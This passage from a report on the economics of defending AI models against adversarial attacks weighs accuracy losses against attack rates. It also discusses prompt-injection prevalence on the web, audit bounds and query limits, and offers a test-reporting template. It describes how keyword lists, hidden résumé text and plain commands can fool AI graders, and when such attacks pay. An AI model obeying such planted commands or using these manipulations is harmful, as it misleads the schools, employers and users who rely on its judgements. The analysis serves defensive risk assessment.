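| CIFAR-10, limit of 8/255 per value | 7.6 points | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, limit of 4/255 per value | 8.5 points | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, limit of 8/255 per value | 17.5 points | 21.6% | 2.7% |

If attacks and ordinary errors are equally harmful, accepting even the smallest of these losses is worthwhile only if attacks make up nearly 4% of predictions. About 1% of résumés contain manipulative hidden text, so it would be worthwhile for a screening company only if attacks were much more harmful than ordinary errors. However, these losses are for image classifiers, and the loss for a text grader could be quite different.

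The figures in the table are also too kind to robust models, because they assume perfect robustness. If $s$ is the attack success rate on the ordinary model and $s'$ the rate on the robust one, the robust model pays only if

$$z<\frac{c_a}{c_n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot(s-s')$$

Allowing for imperfect robustness can change which model is the better choice. On the 8/255 version of CIFAR-10, Bunzel's robust models classify an average of 53.4% of images correctly under attack, so $s-s'$ is about 0.53 even if every attack on the ordinary model works. If 1% of inputs are attacks and a successful attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the tolerable loss of accuracy is 5.4 points. These models lose 7.6 on average, so the ordinary model is better. The formula that assumes perfect robustness puts the tolerable loss at 8.8 points, which would wrongly favour the robust model.

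The most robust model on that test does better, with 75% accuracy under attack. On ordinary images it is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Its tolerable loss is 7.6 points, so it would barely be worth using. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that eleven robust models kept only 39% to 54% accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

### Do most organisations need a robust model?

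Raff and colleagues conclude that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for a robust model. Their two simplifying assumptions both favour robust models, so correcting them strengthens this conclusion. The weak point is $p$, the probability of an attack, because they rate the likelihood of each type of attack using their own judgement. They also rate black-box attempts to fool a finished model as realistic, and that category includes most of the manipulations that pupils, applicants and phishers use.

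They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Robust models seemed most useful when an earlier break-in had exposed the model or its data, or when customers ran the software on their own machines, where an attacker could reverse-engineer it, as happened with the antivirus program Cylance.

In most of the other cases, something simpler would have worked. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and issued $77 million in false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints instead, or registering people in person and then using a cryptographic key. In another case, a printed patch on a hat stops a program from recognising the wearer's face. Anyone who sees the patch can tell the wearer has something to hide, so it may attract the attention they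 want to avoid.

The review left out cases that relied on human effort alone. That rule would exclude Edgenuity's keyword lists and PTE's memorised templates, so the review is not evidence that such attacks are rare. It is more useful as a guide to remedies.

For attacks on a finished model, Raff and colleagues recommend making access harder, for example by requiring a credit card, and adding hand-written rules that are difficult to exploit. They also suggest retraining the model regularly, so that an attack stops working before it has repaid the effort. And they would have every organisation check a random sample of predictions carefully, which puts an upper limit on $p$. If auditors examine $n$ random inputs and find no manipulation, then with 95% confidence

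$$p<\frac{3}{nd}$$

An audit that finds no manipulations in 300 inputs puts $p$ below 1% if the auditors recognise every manipulation, but only below 20% if they recognise one in twenty.

Review can also be cheaper than the attacks it prevents. In the earlier example with a penalty of 400 and a notice rate of 90%, reading about 12% of inputs makes the attack unprofitable. At a dollar per review, that costs about 12 cents per input. If 1% of inputs are attacks, half succeed and each success costs the organisation $100, attacks cost 50 cents per input without review.

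### Publicity and unfamiliar attacks

A low attack rate may not last, because one pupil's trick can reach a whole school in a day. If the share of attacks rises from 0.1% to 10%, the tolerable loss of accuracy rises from about 0.1 percentage points to 9.5, assuming equal costs and 95% accuracy. An organisation that waits until then may need months to build a robust model. Raff and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their other security. They want robustness included in long-term plans, and made an early priority for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

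Even when $p$ is very low, a defence can be worthwhile if one successful attack could be disastrous. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages, or about eight per million. The most susceptible models in its tests obeyed such instructions at most 8% of the time. At those rates, a robust model that loses one percentage point of accuracy is worthwhile only if a successful attack does over 15,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is hard to imagine for a program that summarises recipes, but possible for an agent that can transfer money. An attacker may also be able to steer the agent to a particular page, in which case the average over the whole web would underestimate $p$.

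Attackers can also switch to a manipulation that the robust model was not trained to resist. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that defences typically protect against specific attacks and do little against others. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained Gmail's file-type model on manipulated files. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered soon succeeded nearly every time. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when it allowed changes of up to 10 bytes and to below 90% at 15 bytes. Google instead deployed a cheaper defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key.

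A grader trained to withstand swapped synonyms may still obey a demand for full marks. For that attack, $s-s'$ is close to zero, so the accuracy lost in training brings no benefit. Hand-written rules and detectors can also miss attacks they weren't designed for, as Pearson found when test takers changed templates, but they are usually quicker to replace. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and scalability.

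### The access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build or work with AI systems what outsiders could do with those systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box attacks. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but did not have the model. This supports Raff and colleagues' view that white-box attacks are mostly impractical, but it also means at least a third of the systems were open to black-box attacks. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but saw no outputs, which is the usual position of a job applicant.

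The survey also asked how many inputs an outsider could submit.

| Inputs allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Of 11 black-box attack papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few respondents reported a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with higher limits or none, which make up about 24% of the sample. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would add only about 5 percentage points. To reach many more systems, an attack has to work within a few dozen queries. A keyword list, a hidden skill, or a plain command to a weak grader can do that.

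The answers describe what respondents believed about their own systems in mid-2023, before AI agents were common. Most of their employers had headquarters in Europe or North America. The survey also asked how detectable attacks were, but Grosse and colleagues could not use those answers, which clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100. Respondents apparently didn't know, so the notice rate has to be measured in experiments.

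### A template for reporting a realistic test

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that practitioners who know about the threats still struggle to judge the security of their systems, and that published attacks often use settings unlike their own. A test report would help them more if it included the quantities in the two formulas. The last column gives an invented example.

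| Item | What to report | Example: a homework grader |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Who gains from which error, and any easier way to get the same result | A pupil wants marks and could also ask a chatbot |
| Access | What the attacker knows and sees, and how many attempts the system allows | Sees the mark, one attempt per question |
| Manipulation | Its kind, the effort it takes, and whether it looks abnormal to a reviewer | Keyword list, one minute, obvious |
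| Success | The result that counts, and how often unaltered inputs reach it by chance | Gains a mark 62% of the time, against 7% when the grader rescores unaltered answers |
| Repetition | Success after one attempt and after the permitted number, for each task separately | One attempt only, by subject |
| Live system | The filters, limits and penalties that the test included or left out | Length limit included, penalties left out |
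| Review | Review rates for manipulated and honest inputs, the notice rate, and what the reviewers knew | Teachers open 5% of answers at random, and 19 of 20 noticed the list without a warning |
| False alarms | Honest inputs flagged per 1,000, at a realistic share of attacks | 4 per 1,000 |
| Versions | The model, its settings and the test date | Model name, default settings, November 2026 |

By these entries, a teacher catches 4.75% of the lists (0.05 × 0.95), and the list adds a mark about 55% of the time, after subtracting rises due to chance. If we ignore the minute of effort, the attack is worthwhile unless the penalty is equivalent to at least 11 marks.
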